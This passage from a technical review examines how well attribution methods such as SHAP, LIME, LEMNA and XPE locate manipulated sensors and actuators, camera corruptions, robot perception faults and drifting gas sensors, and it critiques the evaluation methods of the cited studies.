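| SHAP | 0.224, 0.193, 0.214 | 0.167, 0.139, 0.171 |
| LEMNA | 0.246, 0.242, 0.236 | 0.112, 0.083, 0.107 |

In *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025) later tested LIME on attacks, using an LSTM detector and averaging the attributions over the 50 time steps after the alarm. On SWaT, LIME never ranked the manipulated component first and ranked it in the top five in 10.2% of cases. A random ranking of SWaT's 51 components would place it in the top five 9.8% of the time. SHAP ranked it first in 6.3% of cases and in the top five in 21.3%.

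In WADI attacks on a single component, SHAP ranked that component first 71% of the time, while LIME still never did. The 71% comes from at most 14 manipulations, but the gap between 6% and 71% for the same method and type of detector suggests that accuracy depends heavily on the plant and the attacks, so results from one plant are a poor guide to another.

### When to compute the attribution

The second column of results in the table comes from the same attacks and networks as the first, and only the time window differs. Fung and colleagues give timing as one of two main reasons for the poor results. The other is that accuracy varies greatly with the kind of attack, and the attribution methods perform poorly on manipulated on/off actuators.

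An early alarm leaves too few manipulated readings in the input window for any attribution method to work well. If the alarm comes five steps after the manipulation starts, 45 of the window's 50 steps are still healthy. Roughly half of the alarms came within the first 50 steps, and for these SHAP scored 0.279 with the CNN. Raw error also did poorly, at 0.253, although it compares the current reading with its prediction and doesn't need a window full of manipulated values. Some of these alarms may have been unrelated to the attack, since any alarm during the labelled period counted as a detection.

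A late alarm has the opposite problem, because the plant has had time to react. In one SWaT attack, the operators raised the reading of a chemical sensor, which shut down the reverse-osmosis stage. The sensor's own prediction error was too small to set off the GRU's alarm. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, when many other components had deviated from their predicted values.

SHAP did best between these extremes, with a score of 0.113 for alarms that came 50 to 99 steps after the start, but only ten of the CNN's 103 alarms fell into that range. The table gives a better comparison because it covers the same attacks at both moments. When the window began exactly with the manipulation, every attribution method improved, and LEMNA's score fell by more than half. Fung and colleagues conclude that the attribution methods then outperform raw error, but their results clearly support this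 only for LEMNA. SHAP is slightly better than raw error for two networks and slightly worse for the third.

An operator does not know when a manipulation began, so this timing is unavailable during an incident. It may be useful afterwards, when someone can search the plant's records for the likely start. The attribution methods worked about as well on manipulations that the detector had missed. With the CNN, LEMNA scored 0.106 on the missed manipulations and 0.112 on the detected ones. The score for raw error worsened from 0.164 on detected manipulations to 0.334 on missed ones, as expected when the errors are too small to raise an alarm.

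Most recorded attacks hold a component at a constant value, like a stuck sensor. For the chemical plant, Fung and colleagues also simulated a constant offset and a steady drift that reached the same size. They could compare the three versions on only five sensors, those where all three networks detected every version. The CNN took an average of 200 seconds to detect the constant value, 694 for the offset and 1,232 for the drift. SHAP's score at the alarm worsened from 0.223 for the constant value to 0.415 for the offset and 0.362 for the drift. LEMNA's went from 0.117 to 0.423 and 0.551, which is no better than guessing. Five sensors is a small sample, but sensors usually age through offset and drift, so good results on constant-value attacks may not carry over to ordinary wear.

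### Combining methods

Raw error worked best on sensors and soon after an attack started, while the saliency map and LEMNA needed more time and did better on actuators with a continuous range. So Fung and colleagues rescaled the three scores and averaged them, giving the saliency map and LEMNA extra weight for actuators. The combination beat each individual method at most points in time, including after a real alarm, when the start of the attack was unknown. It did best 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm, with the extra weight set to 2.5. The researchers chose these settings using the same attacks on which they measured the improvement, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

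The usefulness of such rankings depends on how many components an operator is willing to check. In a survey of seven people who work with control systems, a list of 20 components that omits the component responsible 10% of the time scored 3.1 out of 5 for usefulness. A list of two that omits it 70% of the time scored 1.3.

### Which failures could come from mismatch

Fung and colleagues did not vary the perturbation source for SHAP or LEMNA while keeping everything else fixed, so their results can't be used to quantify the effect of mismatch. The results do include evidence of other causes of error. The saliency map, which doesn't alter inputs, did worse than SHAP at the time of the alarm with all three networks. Any method that looks for the source of the fault in the detector's inputs does worse when the window contains too little of the manipulation or the alarm comes after the fault has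 spread. Small manipulations were also harder to trace with every method, including raw error.

Mismatch is a more plausible cause of the poor results for on/off components. With a known start, SHAP did worse on these, scoring between 0.275 and 0.333, than on actuators with a continuous range, where it scored 0.06 or less. Fung and colleagues suspect that the methods fail because they treat a valve's two states as points on a continuous scale. A method that adds random noise would indeed test the detector on a valve that is 40% open, which the real valve never is. But raw error, which alters no inputs, did even worse on these components, scoring between 0.330 and 0.361, so mismatch cannot be the whole explanation.

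In the preliminary test, SHAP did well when one input was shifted and the others were left alone, which is close to how LIME and SHAP alter inputs. It did badly in a real attack, where the other components react. A mismatch would produce this pattern, but so would the change in timing, the ordinary prediction errors of the other components, or a large error in a component that merely reacted.

### Tests that changed the altered inputs

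Two later studies on SWaT come closer to isolating the perturbation source. The first, *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025), explains a detector that receives ten seconds of data with 69 values per second, or 690 numbers. Ordinary SHAP gives each number its own attribution, and the software then sums them by component. ShaTS replaces a component's whole ten-second record at once and computes one attribution for it. Both methods used marginal replacement with the same 500 background windows. Ordinary SHAP ranked a manipulated component first in 6 of 21 detected attacks, and ShaTS did so in 14.

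Part of this gain may come from more realistic inputs. Ordinary SHAP can splice together water levels from two different moments, so that the level jumps up and down from one second to the next. It can also mark a valve as open and closed at once, because each state has its own yes-or-no input. ShaTS avoids both problems. However, it also estimates only 44 attributions from 880 sampled combinations, while ordinary SHAP estimates 690 from 3,428. Sampling error alone might account for much of ordinary SHAP's poor result.

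Even with grouping, both methods could attribute a fault to the sensors it affected rather than to its source. In one attack, the operators manipulated a valve in the first stage, but both methods gave the largest attributions to that stage's level sensor and flow meter.

Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, changed the source of the replacement values by using a form of conditional replacement. For each sensor in turn, their method finds the three normal windows in which all the other sensors behave most as they do now. It then copies the sensor's values from those windows and records how far the detector's anomaly score falls.

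The researchers counted how many of the manipulated components were ranked in the top three. Kernel SHAP reached 5.5%, slightly below the 5.9% expected from ranking the 51 components at random. ShaTS reached 39.3%, and the better of two versions of the new method reached 53.7%. The largest improvement came from ShaTS, which still uses marginal replacement. The remaining gain reflects the effect of the perturbation source only imperfectly, because the new method also drops the Shapley formula. Mishra and colleagues isolated that effect by comparing randomly chosen normal windows with similar ones inside their own method. Similar windows showed the component at fault more clearly, but the researchers illustrate this with example heatmaps and give no success rates.

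They also prove a limit on how much the choice can matter. For sensor $j$, with both attributions computed by replacing that sensor alone,

$$|\phi_j^{\text{cond}}-\phi_j^{\text{marg}}|\le L\cdot W_1.$$

Here $L$ is the most the detector's score can change per unit change in sensor $j$'s record. $W_1$ measures the distance between the sensor's normal values overall and the values it usually takes when the other sensors read as they do now. If the other sensors carry no information about sensor $j$, then $W_1$ is zero and the two attributions agree. Mishra and colleagues call the difference a bias of marginal replacement, but the inequality is symmetric in the two attributions, so it does not show which is closer to the true fault.

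Conditional replacement left many faults unidentified. The better version ranked all manipulated components in the top three for 17 of the 36 attacks, some of them for 5 and none for 14. The success rate fell from 59.2% with windows of 5 time steps to 28.7% with windows of 500. One likely reason is that a long window contains more of the plant's reaction to the attack. The method also needs normal windows that resemble the present state of the other sensors, and there may be none after an overflow or a shutdown.

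### Weakened actuators on a spacecraft

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Explainable Machine Learning for Spacecraft Actuator Fault Detection*, Narayan and Martin of the University of Maryland simulated a spacecraft with six thrusters and three reaction wheels, which turn the craft by changing their own spin. In one scenario, the craft had to hold its orientation against a small constant torque. In the other, it approached a second craft from 100 metres away, with either fixed or random starting conditions.

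In each run, one kind of actuator lost part of its strength along one axis for a limited time. With a remaining strength of 0.25, for example, a wheel delivered a quarter of the torque the controller commanded. Narayan and Martin trained a random forest on 15 simulated flights with labelled faults to detect when a fault was present. They then applied LIME and TreeSHAP to 1,000 test flights per scenario, only at moments when the forest had correctly detected a fault, and averaged the attributions over each flight.

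The correct inputs were the commands to the weakened actuators and the force or torque these delivered, so there were two for a wheel and three for a pair of thrusters. During the approach, LIME ranked at least one correct input in the top three in 73% of flights from fixed starting conditions and 60% from random ones. For SHAP, the figures were 82% and 64%. LIME ranked a correct input first in 36% of flights from fixed conditions and 27% from random ones, and SHAP did so in 49% and 32%.

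These rates should be compared with chance, because the forest sometimes received very few inputs. In the approach scenario, Narayan and Martin added between 0 and 19 irrelevant inputs. If each number was equally likely, a random ranking would put a correct input in the top three for about 56% of wheel faults and two thirds of thruster faults, and first for about 26% and 33%, respectively. SHAP did clearly better than chance when the starting conditions were fixed, but neither method did when they were random.

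The explanations were worse for mild faults, for forests with many inputs, and for less accurate forests. Narayan and Martin scored each attribution by its similarity to an ideal one, with 1 as a perfect match. For data from fixed conditions, SHAP averaged 0.81 in easy cases and 0.72 in hard ones, while LIME averaged 0.73 and 0.52. For data from random conditions, where the forest detected faults much less reliably, SHAP averaged 0.70 in easy cases and 0.50 in hard ones, and LIME averaged 0.63 and 0.48. LIME's explanations also got worse the later a fault began, but SHAP's hardly did.

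### Do labelled faults explain the difference?

The forest was trained on labelled faults, whereas the detectors of Fung and colleagues were trained only on normal operation. Labelled faults could help because the model learns which inputs distinguish a fault from normal operation, and because LIME and SHAP then draw their altered inputs from data that includes faulty examples, which reduces the mismatch.

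The *ShaTS* experiment suggests that training on labelled attacks is not enough for SHAP to identify manipulated components reliably. Franco de la Peña and colleagues also trained their detector on labelled attacks, including other parts of the attacks they used for testing, and 12% of their background windows came from attacks. Ordinary SHAP still ranked a manipulated component first in only 6 of 21 cases. No study has compared the same detector with and without labels, so how much the labels help is unknown.

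The Maryland design's choice of inputs probably helped more. The forest received both the command to each actuator and the resulting force or torque, so a weakened actuator showed up directly as a gap between two inputs. A faulty sensor can rarely be checked this way, because the plant usually has no second channel that carries the true value. An engineer would need a reference instrument beside each sensor to get one.

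The training data also revealed the location of the fault, because within each run the 15 training flights and the test flight all had their fault in the same kind of actuator and on the same axis. A forest trained only on x-axis wheel faults does not learn to recognise a y-axis wheel fault, and its attributions will tend to favour the x-axis whatever has failed. Fang and Blum's classifiers had the same limitation, since they covered only a fault at sensor 1. The Maryland results therefore show that LIME and SHAP can often recover what a good classifier has learned about a known fault. Finding an unknown fault would require a forest trained on faults of every actuator.

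## Cameras with dirty lenses and other image faults

A camera produces thousands or millions of readings, at least one for each pixel. Dirt on the lens changes many of them at once, and a model that worked well on clean images may fail. Partial-shift replacement gave the right answer for the two thermometers because we knew what both would have read without the fault, but with a dirty lens we have no clean picture of the same scene for comparison.

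*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called Explanatory Performance Estimation (XPE). XPE pairs each degraded image with a likely clean version from an archive, restores parts of the degraded image from that version, and uses the Shapley formula to divide the resulting change in the model's loss among the pixels. The perturbations therefore use an estimate of what the camera would have recorded without the fault.

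### Pairing degraded images with clean ones

Optimal transport is a mathematical method for turning one collection into another at the lowest total cost. A common illustration is a plan for moving several heaps of sand into several holes with as little carrying as possible. In XPE, the two collections are a set of clean images and a set of degraded ones, and the cost of a pair is normally the squared difference between the images, summed over all pixels. With equally many images in both sets, the cheapest plan usually gives each degraded image $x_i$ one clean partner $\tilde x_{\pi(i)}$, and the pairing $\pi$ minimises

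$$\sum_i \lVert x_i-\tilde x_{\pi(i)}\rVert^2 .$$

Single-pixel images show why the total matters. Suppose two clean images have the values 0 and 10, and stray light adds 8 to each, making them 8 and 18. The clean value nearest to both is 10, so a search for the nearest match would pair the 8 wrongly. Optimal transport chooses the pairing with the smallest total squared difference. Pairing 8 with 0 and 18 with 10 gives $64+64=128$, while the other pairing gives $4+324=328$, so optimal transport finds the right pairs.

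The pairing goes wrong if the camera sees different scenes after the fault. If both degraded images show the brighter scene, their values are 18 and 18, and one of them still has to be paired with the clean image whose value is 0. If two classes of object were equally common in the archive but now occur in a ratio of 80 to 20, a one-to-one pairing gives at least 30% of the degraded images a partner from the wrong class. *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift* (Rakotomamonjy, Flamary and colleagues, 2020) deals with this problem in a related task by estimating the new proportions and reweighting the old data to fit them. XPE has no such correction, and it cannot separate the fault from other changes that happened at the same time. If the clean archive is from summer and the dirty images are from winter, the pairs differ by snow as well as dirt, and XPE treats both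 as part of the shift.

Pairing also gets harder as a fault grows. In *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025) used direct pairing to estimate a large image network's accuracy on 500 photographs from ten classes as they gradually applied changes such as blur, lower contrast and rotation. Direct pairing misjudged the accuracy by 13 percentage points on average, the worst result of the six methods that needed no new labels. Pairing each batch with the one before it, and following the chain back to the labelled images, reduced the error to 5 points. Such a chain requires images from every stage of the deterioration. The study used it only to estimate accuracy, so nobody yet knows whether it would improve XPE's attributions.

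### From pairs to attributions

Let $x$ be a degraded image, $\tilde x$ its clean partner and $\tilde y$ the partner's label. The degraded image has no label of its own, so XPE borrows this one. Its value function is

$$v(S)=\mathcal L\big(f(x_S,\tilde x_{\bar S}),\,\tilde y\big),$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the loss. The pixels in $S$ keep their degraded values, and the others take the partner's values. With no pixels in $S$, the model receives the clean partner, and with all of them it receives the degraded image. The attributions therefore add up to the estimated rise in loss.

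Suppose a smudge covers three regions of a handwritten 4. Region A closes the gap at the top, region B thickens a stroke, and region C lies in the empty margin. The loss is 0.1 for the clean image, 1.1 if only A is dirty, 0.1 if only B is dirty, and 2.1 if both are. Dirt in C never changes the loss. Dirt in A adds 1 to the loss if B is clean and 2 if B is dirty, so A's attribution is the average, 1.5. By the same calculation, B receives 0.5 and C receives 0.

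XPE estimates which parts of the dirt harm this particular model, so it can score region C differently from the others even though all are equally dirty. To find the dirt itself, an operator could subtract the clean partner from the degraded image. In one of Decker and colleagues' examples, the model read a 4 crossed by a zigzag line as a 9, and XPE highlighted the part of the line that joined the top of the 4. They also compared two networks on the same corrupted digits and found that marks near the edge of the image misled the simpler network, while the other mostly ignored them.

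A variant called XPPE replaces the loss with the entropy of the model's output, which is high when the model spreads its probability evenly over the classes. XPPE needs no label, and Decker and colleagues suggest it for faults that make the borrowed labels unreliable. But if the smudge turns the 4 into a clear 9, the model may be confident and wrong. The entropy then stays low, so there is little for XPPE to explain.

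### When the correct label survives the fault

XPE can estimate the loss only if the borrowed label is usually correct. Decker and colleagues call a shift $\varepsilon$-approximately label-preserving if some transformation $T$ turns the clean images into the degraded ones and, for every image, the probabilities of its possible labels change by at most $\varepsilon$. They measure this change as the largest difference in the probability of any set of labels. For a loss whose size never exceeds 1, they prove that

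$$\big|\mathcal L_{\text{true}}-\mathcal L_{\text{estimated}}\big|\le 2\varepsilon .$$

With $\varepsilon=0.05$, an estimated error rate of 20% means the true rate lies between 10% and 30%. For a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, the same argument gives a bound of $\varepsilon$ instead of $2\varepsilon$, which narrows the range to between 15% and 25%.

The bound applies to the average loss over a set of images and does not determine how to divide that loss among pixels. It also assumes the true transformation, while XPE uses only estimated pairs, which add their own errors. Decker and colleagues used cross-entropy in their image experiment, and the bound does not cover that loss because it has no upper limit.

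A fault violates the assumption if it destroys the information that determines the label. Opaque mud can block a camera completely, according to *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022). *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) lists broken shutters that turn the image black, and several faults that leave no image at all. If ten classes are equally common, a black image leaves each of them with a probability of 10%, even though the clean image would have determined the label. Here $\varepsilon$ is 0.9, and the bound of 1.8 is useless because the loss can't exceed 1. Since all black images are identical, no pairing is better than another, and each borrowed label is a guess. The estimated average loss may still be right if the classes are as common as before, but the explanation of any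 single image is arbitrary.

The assumption also fails if the real object has changed. When a camera checks products for defects, a dark spot on the lens doesn't affect whether a product is good, but an identical spot on the product makes it defective. In the second case, the clean partner's label is still "good", so XPE treats the model's correct warning as an error and attributes the supposed loss to the spot. The image alone may not show where the spot is, which is the old problem of telling a faulty sensor from a faulty machine.

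Some wrong pairs would hide the damage the operator is looking for. If a smudge makes a 4 look like a 9, the smudged image's closest match may be a clean 9. XPE would then use 9 as the correct label, so the model's answer of 9 would appear right and the estimated loss would be low. One-to-one pairing makes this less likely, because the degraded 9s are also candidates for the same clean 9s, but it does not rule it out.

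### Four image datasets and eight simulated faults

Decker and colleagues tested XPE on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing, medical images of organs, and chest X-rays for detecting pneumonia. For each dataset they trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, and applied eight simulated corruptions to the images, including fog, spatter, dotted lines, zigzags, and changes in brightness and contrast. They evaluated the explanations on 500 test images per dataset.

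They compared XPE with two baselines that resemble existing monitoring practice. The attribution difference computes ordinary SHAP values for the degraded image and its clean partner, then takes the absolute difference at each pixel. Monitoring services from Amazon and Google similarly treat changing attributions as a warning sign. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) finds such changes useful for detecting a shift that affects the model, but acknowledges that they cannot predict a loss of performance without labels or further assumptions. The other baseline, attribution times shift, does not require paired images. It keeps the degraded image's SHAP values only for pixels whose distribution has changed significantly since the archive. Both baselines replace unknown pixels with zeros and explain the model's output instead of its loss.

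The main measure, shift-faithfulness, is based on restoring random sets of 64 pixels in a degraded image. It is the correlation, across 100 such sets, between the fall in loss from restoring each set and the summed attributions of its pixels. A score of 1 means that the attributions predict the recovery perfectly, up to a change of scale, and 0 means that they don't help predict it.

| Images and corruption | XPE | XPPE | Attribution difference | Attribution times shift |
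|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, dotted line | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Digits, fog | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Clothing, fog | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Organs, fog | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Chest X-rays, dotted line | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Chest X-rays, fog | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

XPE had the highest score in 31 of the 32 combinations of dataset and corruption. The exception was digits with altered brightness, where XPPE scored slightly higher. XPE scored between 0.68 and 0.82 for dotted lines, zigzags and impulse noise, which change only some of the pixels, but between 0.25 and 0.72 for fog, brightness and contrast, which affect the whole image.

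In every test, more than 85% of the pairs had matching labels. The pairing may have been easier than in practice, because Decker and colleagues made the degraded images from clean ones and appear to have left the originals in the archive. For digits with a dotted line, XPE's attributions were about as concentrated as if they were spread evenly over 13 of the 784 pixels. Two different drawings of the same digit differ in far more pixels than that, so XPE probably often paired the degraded image with its exact original. An archive from a real camera would contain similar scenes but not the exact originals, and ordinary differences between the paired scenes would appear in the attributions.

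### Why shift-faithfulness favours XPE

The definition of shift-faithfulness calls for the true clean image, but in the experiment Decker and colleagues restored the pixels from the estimated partners, the same images that XPE uses. For a set $K$ of restored pixels, and as long as the borrowed label is correct, the fall in loss is

$$v(N)-v(N\setminus K),$$

with $v$ as XPE's own value function and $N$ as the set of all pixels. The score therefore compares XPE's attributions with almost the same quantity that XPE divides up to produce them. If the loss were a plain sum of one term per pixel, exact XPE attributions would score 1 with any partner of the right class, however little it resembled the true scene.

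A high score is still informative, because a network's loss is not a plain sum, so the Shapley values might have summarised it badly. But the score does not test whether the partners are right. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* argues that a faithfulness metric defined by a procedure can itself count as an explanation method. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026), a benchmark of image explanations, guards against one version of this problem by filling removed pixels with the dataset's average colour, because some of the methods it tests fill them with black.

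The comparison also can't show how much XPE gains from its matched perturbation source, because XPE differs from the baselines both in its replacement values and in explaining the loss. XPPE, which uses the same partners as XPE but explains the entropy, gives some idea of how much the second difference matters. On clothing in fog it scored 0.06 against XPE's 0.72, so matched replacements alone did not produce a high score. Isolating the effect of the perturbation source would require comparing XPE with a loss attribution that uses ordinary background data, like the one for the swapped operating rooms.

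### Two tests that depend less on XPE's own replacements

Decker and colleagues also removed the 5% of pixels with the largest attributions from each image, retrained the network on the reduced images, and measured how much of the rise in loss caused by the fault remained. With XPE, 37% remained for digits, 20% for clothing, 48% for organs and 96% for chest X-rays. On the chest X-rays, XPPE did marginally better, at 92%, and both baselines made the rise larger.

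The chest X-rays they chose as illustrations look more convincing. In patients without pneumonia, XPE highlighted corrupted spots inside the lungs that resembled signs of the disease. But a method can produce a few good examples and still perform poorly on average, and an operator cannot tell from a single highlighted image whether it is one of the good ones. However, the retraining result also has a weakness, because the retrained network is no longer the one that the attributions explained. *EvalAttAI* (2023) raises this objection to all such tests.

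Another experiment more closely resembles ordinary sensor dropout. In each of four tabular datasets, Decker and colleagues deleted a quarter of the values in one column and filled the gaps with the column's average. Over 500 rows, they then correlated the column's attribution with the true change in loss, calculated from the real labels and the values they had deleted. XPE beat both baselines for all eight combinations of dataset and model, but its correlation was only between 0.03 and 0.12 in seven of them and 0.43 in the other. Three quarters of the rows had not changed, so any attribution the column received in those rows came from pairing them with different rows.

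These correlations are much lower than the shift-faithfulness scores, which is a reason to doubt that XPE would work as well on a plant's sensor readings as it seemed to on corrupted digits. The gap does not measure how much the circular scoring inflated XPE's scores on images, because the data and models also differ.

### Simulated dirt and real dirt

Decker and colleagues used software to create the image corruptions, modelling them on *MNIST-C* (2019), a collection of digits with corruptions chosen to leave each digit recognisable to a person. This choice made XPE's main assumption close to true.

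Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, warn that a simulated fault may look like a real one but differ in structure. Defocus blur depends on each object's distance, and motion blur depends on how the camera and objects move during the exposure. A standard software blur is uniform across the image, so a detector that copes with it may fail on real blur. Two programs' versions of "Gaussian blur" can also differ in strength at the same nominal level.

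Researchers can collect real pairs of dirty and clean images. *TiledSoilingNet* (2020), which describes a detector for dirt on car cameras, mentions an earlier setup in which two cameras recorded the same scene at the same time, one with water dripped on its lens and the other with a clean lens. Researchers could use such pairs to check XPE's estimated partners against real clean images. A parked car with an automatic lens cleaner offers a simpler check, since pictures taken just before and just after cleaning show nearly the same scene.

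### What removing a fault would change for a robot

A robot's operator may care less about individual pixels than about whether to turn on a light or clean the lens. Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, studied that choice in October 2026 for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. For each fault $k$ among the faults $c$ that are present, they define the attribution as the fall in the probability of failure if that fault alone disappeared:

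$$\Delta_k=r(c)-r(c\setminus k).$$

The direct way to measure this is to repeat the task many times with and without each fault, which is slow and may damage the robot. Sobolewski and colleagues instead train a separate model to predict the difference from one camera image and the instruction:

1. Record attempts at a task under various known faults, and note which faults were present and whether the robot failed.
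2. Use a pretrained network to convert each image and instruction into a list of numbers.
3. Train two small networks to derive a description of the scene and a description of the faults from this list. The fault description has a separate block of numbers for each kind of fault, and training pushes a block towards zero when its fault is absent.
4. Train a third network to predict the probability of failure from both descriptions.
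5. To estimate the effect of removing fog, set the fog block to zero and predict again. The attribution is the fall in predicted risk, or zero if the risk does not fall.

This resembles partial-shift replacement, but it restores part of a learned description instead of part of the image. Setting the block to zero imitates removing fog only if zero represents "no fog", so training also compares the predicted risk after zeroing a block with the predicted risk in recordings without that fault. The separation was imperfect, since a test network could still partly detect the faults from the scene description.

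Sobolewski and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that had to put a cube in a bowl. They physically dimmed the room and added a distracting object, but used software to add blur and fog to the camera images. They recorded 150 attempts, 25 in each of six conditions: no fault, each of the four faults alone, and blur with fog. For comparison, they asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose AI model, to rate how responsible each fault was for a failure, and rescaled its ratings to between 0 and 1.

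| Fault | Measured effect | Estimated effect | Rating by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-darkness | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Fog | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Blur | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Added object | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

The estimates are very close to the measured effects, but this was an easy test. It used only one task, and the measured effects came from all 150 attempts, including those used for training, so a plain table of average failure rates would have matched them exactly. The measured values are also uncertain because each condition had only 25 attempts. The 0.04 for the added object amounts to one extra failure, and the value for fog could easily be off by 0.2 in either direction. None of the faults was real dirt on a lens. The two physical changes had the largest and smallest effects, so the hardware test does not show how well the method handles a physical fault of moderate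 strength.

The simulations were broader, with ten tasks, six kinds of fault, 17 combinations of faults and 2,500 attempts for each of two robot models. For single faults, the estimated effects differed from the measured ones by an average of 0.095 for OpenVLA and 0.019 for $\pi_{0.5}$. A simpler predictor without separate descriptions recognised the faults with more than 90% accuracy but estimated their effects poorly, with an average error of 0.416 for OpenVLA. It predicted failure directly from the image features without using its list of detected faults, so deleting a fault from the list did not change the prediction.

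The effect also depends on the robot model. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), the benchmark that supplied the simulated faults, reports that when the camera viewpoint changed, OpenVLA succeeded in 0.8% of trials and a fine-tuned version, OpenVLA-OFT, in 56.4%. Someone judging the viewpoint change from the image alone could not predict this difference.

When several faults occur together, the effect of removing one can differ greatly from its Shapley value. In the smudged 4, cleaning region A would lower the loss by 2.0 and cleaning region B would lower it by 1.0, although their attributions are 1.5 and 0.5. For OpenVLA with bad lighting and a shifted viewpoint, Sobolewski and colleagues' model predicted that correcting the light alone would reduce the risk of failure by 0.04, correcting the viewpoint alone by 0.19, and correcting both by 0.86. The Shapley formula applied to these figures would give about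 0.36 to the light and 0.51 to the viewpoint. These values divide the total harm fairly between the two faults, but the relevant figure for an operator who could fix only the light is the predicted reduction of 0.04.

Sobolewski and colleagues' method needs a record of failures and successes, with a label for every fault present, to produce such estimates. LIME and SHAP need only a model to query and a source of altered inputs. XPE needs labels for the clean images but not for the degraded ones. The Sobolewski method doesn't need to query the robot's model, however, and it measures failure at the task instead of a change in the model's output. The researchers found that the image features could often reveal an unfamiliar fault, but the method can estimate the effect of removing a fault only if its training data includes attempts under that kind of fault.

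## Ageing gas sensors and an air-quality network

A gas sensor usually loses accuracy over months or years, so the fault seldom has a clear start. Some researchers have studied how poorer readings affect SHAP values, and others propose using changes in SHAP values as an alarm for ageing sensors. Such an alarm helps only if an engineer can tell why the SHAP values have changed.

### Noisy training data in Helsinki

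In *Uncertainty-Awareness in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI) for Sensor Network Metrology*, Vedurmudi, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) studied an air-quality network in Helsinki. They trained two kinds of model to estimate ozone from weather and air-quality readings across the city. One used bagging, which trains many decision trees on random samples of the data and averages their outputs. The other used XGBoost, which adds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The researchers took typical measurement uncertainties from manufacturers' specifications and repeatedly added random errors of that size to the training data. They then scaled up the errors to imitate increasingly degraded sensors.

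The overall ranking of the inputs stayed fairly stable as the errors grew, but the attributions for single predictions varied increasingly. The ranking averages over many predictions, so changes in opposite directions partly cancel, and it can look stable even when individual explanations are not. Temperature and wind had the largest attributions, and these also varied the most. That may be partly because the same relative change is larger in absolute terms for a larger attribution. If noise changes every attribution by 10%, an attribution of 20 moves by 2, while an attribution of 2 moves by only 0.2.

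XGBoost's attributions changed more than bagging's, probably because averaging many trees smooths out errors that XGBoost fits. Explanations were more stable where the sensors were closer together. The opposite would have been just as plausible, because neighbouring sensors give similar readings, so each newly trained model could have relied on a different one.

The experiment imitates training on worse data, which differs from using a model while its sensors age. Because the noise went into the training data, the model changed along with its explanation. Take a linear model with one input, whose true values have variance $\sigma^2$ and whose training readings contain independent noise with variance $\tau^2$. Regression then estimates the coefficient as

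$$w\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}.$$

If the noise has half the standard deviation of the true values, the coefficient falls by 20%. The attribution of any reading also falls by 20%, even if the sensor that produced it works perfectly. When a sensor ages after training, the coefficient stays the same and the reading changes instead.

Random measurement error also imitates ageing poorly. Errors that are independent from one reading to the next mostly cancel in an average, so averaging 100 readings reduces a typical error of 0.3 degrees to 0.03 but leaves a drift of 0.3 degrees unchanged. A manufacturer's specification may include a constant calibration error, but it normally describes a sensor in good condition rather than one that has been outdoors for three years.

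Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) explained neural networks that classify disturbances in electrical power, and found that adding noise changed the explanations more than rescaling the signal or shifting it in time. Testing explanations with added noise could therefore exaggerate the effect of a sensor that has only become less sensitive. *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing* (2026) simulates something closer to ageing, with several types of drift that develop in stages and a model that processes the samples in time order.

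### Three years of gas measurements

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012) records real sensor ageing. Researchers in San Diego collected its 13,910 measurements between January 2007 and February 2011 by exposing 16 metal-oxide sensors to six gases. Each sensor's electrical resistance changes when gas molecules settle on its surface.

*Chemical gas sensor array dataset* (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta, 2015) describes the procedure. The 16 sensors, four each of four commercial types, sat in a small airtight chamber. Each measurement consisted of 50 seconds of clean air, then 100 seconds of gas, then another 200 seconds of clean air. Eight numbers summarise each sensor's response: two for the size of the resistance change and six for how it rises and falls. A model therefore receives 128 inputs.

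The laboratory knew the gas dose and kept the gas flow and the sensors' heater voltage constant. If the same dose of the same gas gives a different response three years later, the sensors are the most likely cause. Classifiers trained and tested within a single batch of data could still identify the gas correctly in 98.9% to 100% of cases in each of the first nine batches. Drift becomes a problem when a model trained on old readings is used on new ones.

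Drift can also change the relationships between sensors. *Multiplex Network-Based Approach to Gas Sensing* (2025) found that the connections between gas sensors stayed strong for some gases and weakened for others. Conditional replacement estimated from early data would then fill in values that no longer occur alongside the known readings.

The dataset has ten batches in time order, which differ in size and in the share of each gas as well as in sensor age. The smallest batch contains 161 measurements and the largest 3,613. Ammonia accounts for 16% of the first batch, 43% of the second and 49% of the eighth. Toluene is missing from the third, fourth and fifth.

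### SHAP values from batch to batch

In *SHAP-Based Framework for Temporal Detection of Sensor Drift in Gas Sensor Arrays*, Çınar, Yüksek and colleagues (2025) trained an XGBoost classifier on this dataset and computed SHAP values for each batch. The importance of several sensor channels changed clearly over time, even when the classifier's accuracy stayed the same. They regard this change as an early warning of drift that also shows which sensors are drifting.

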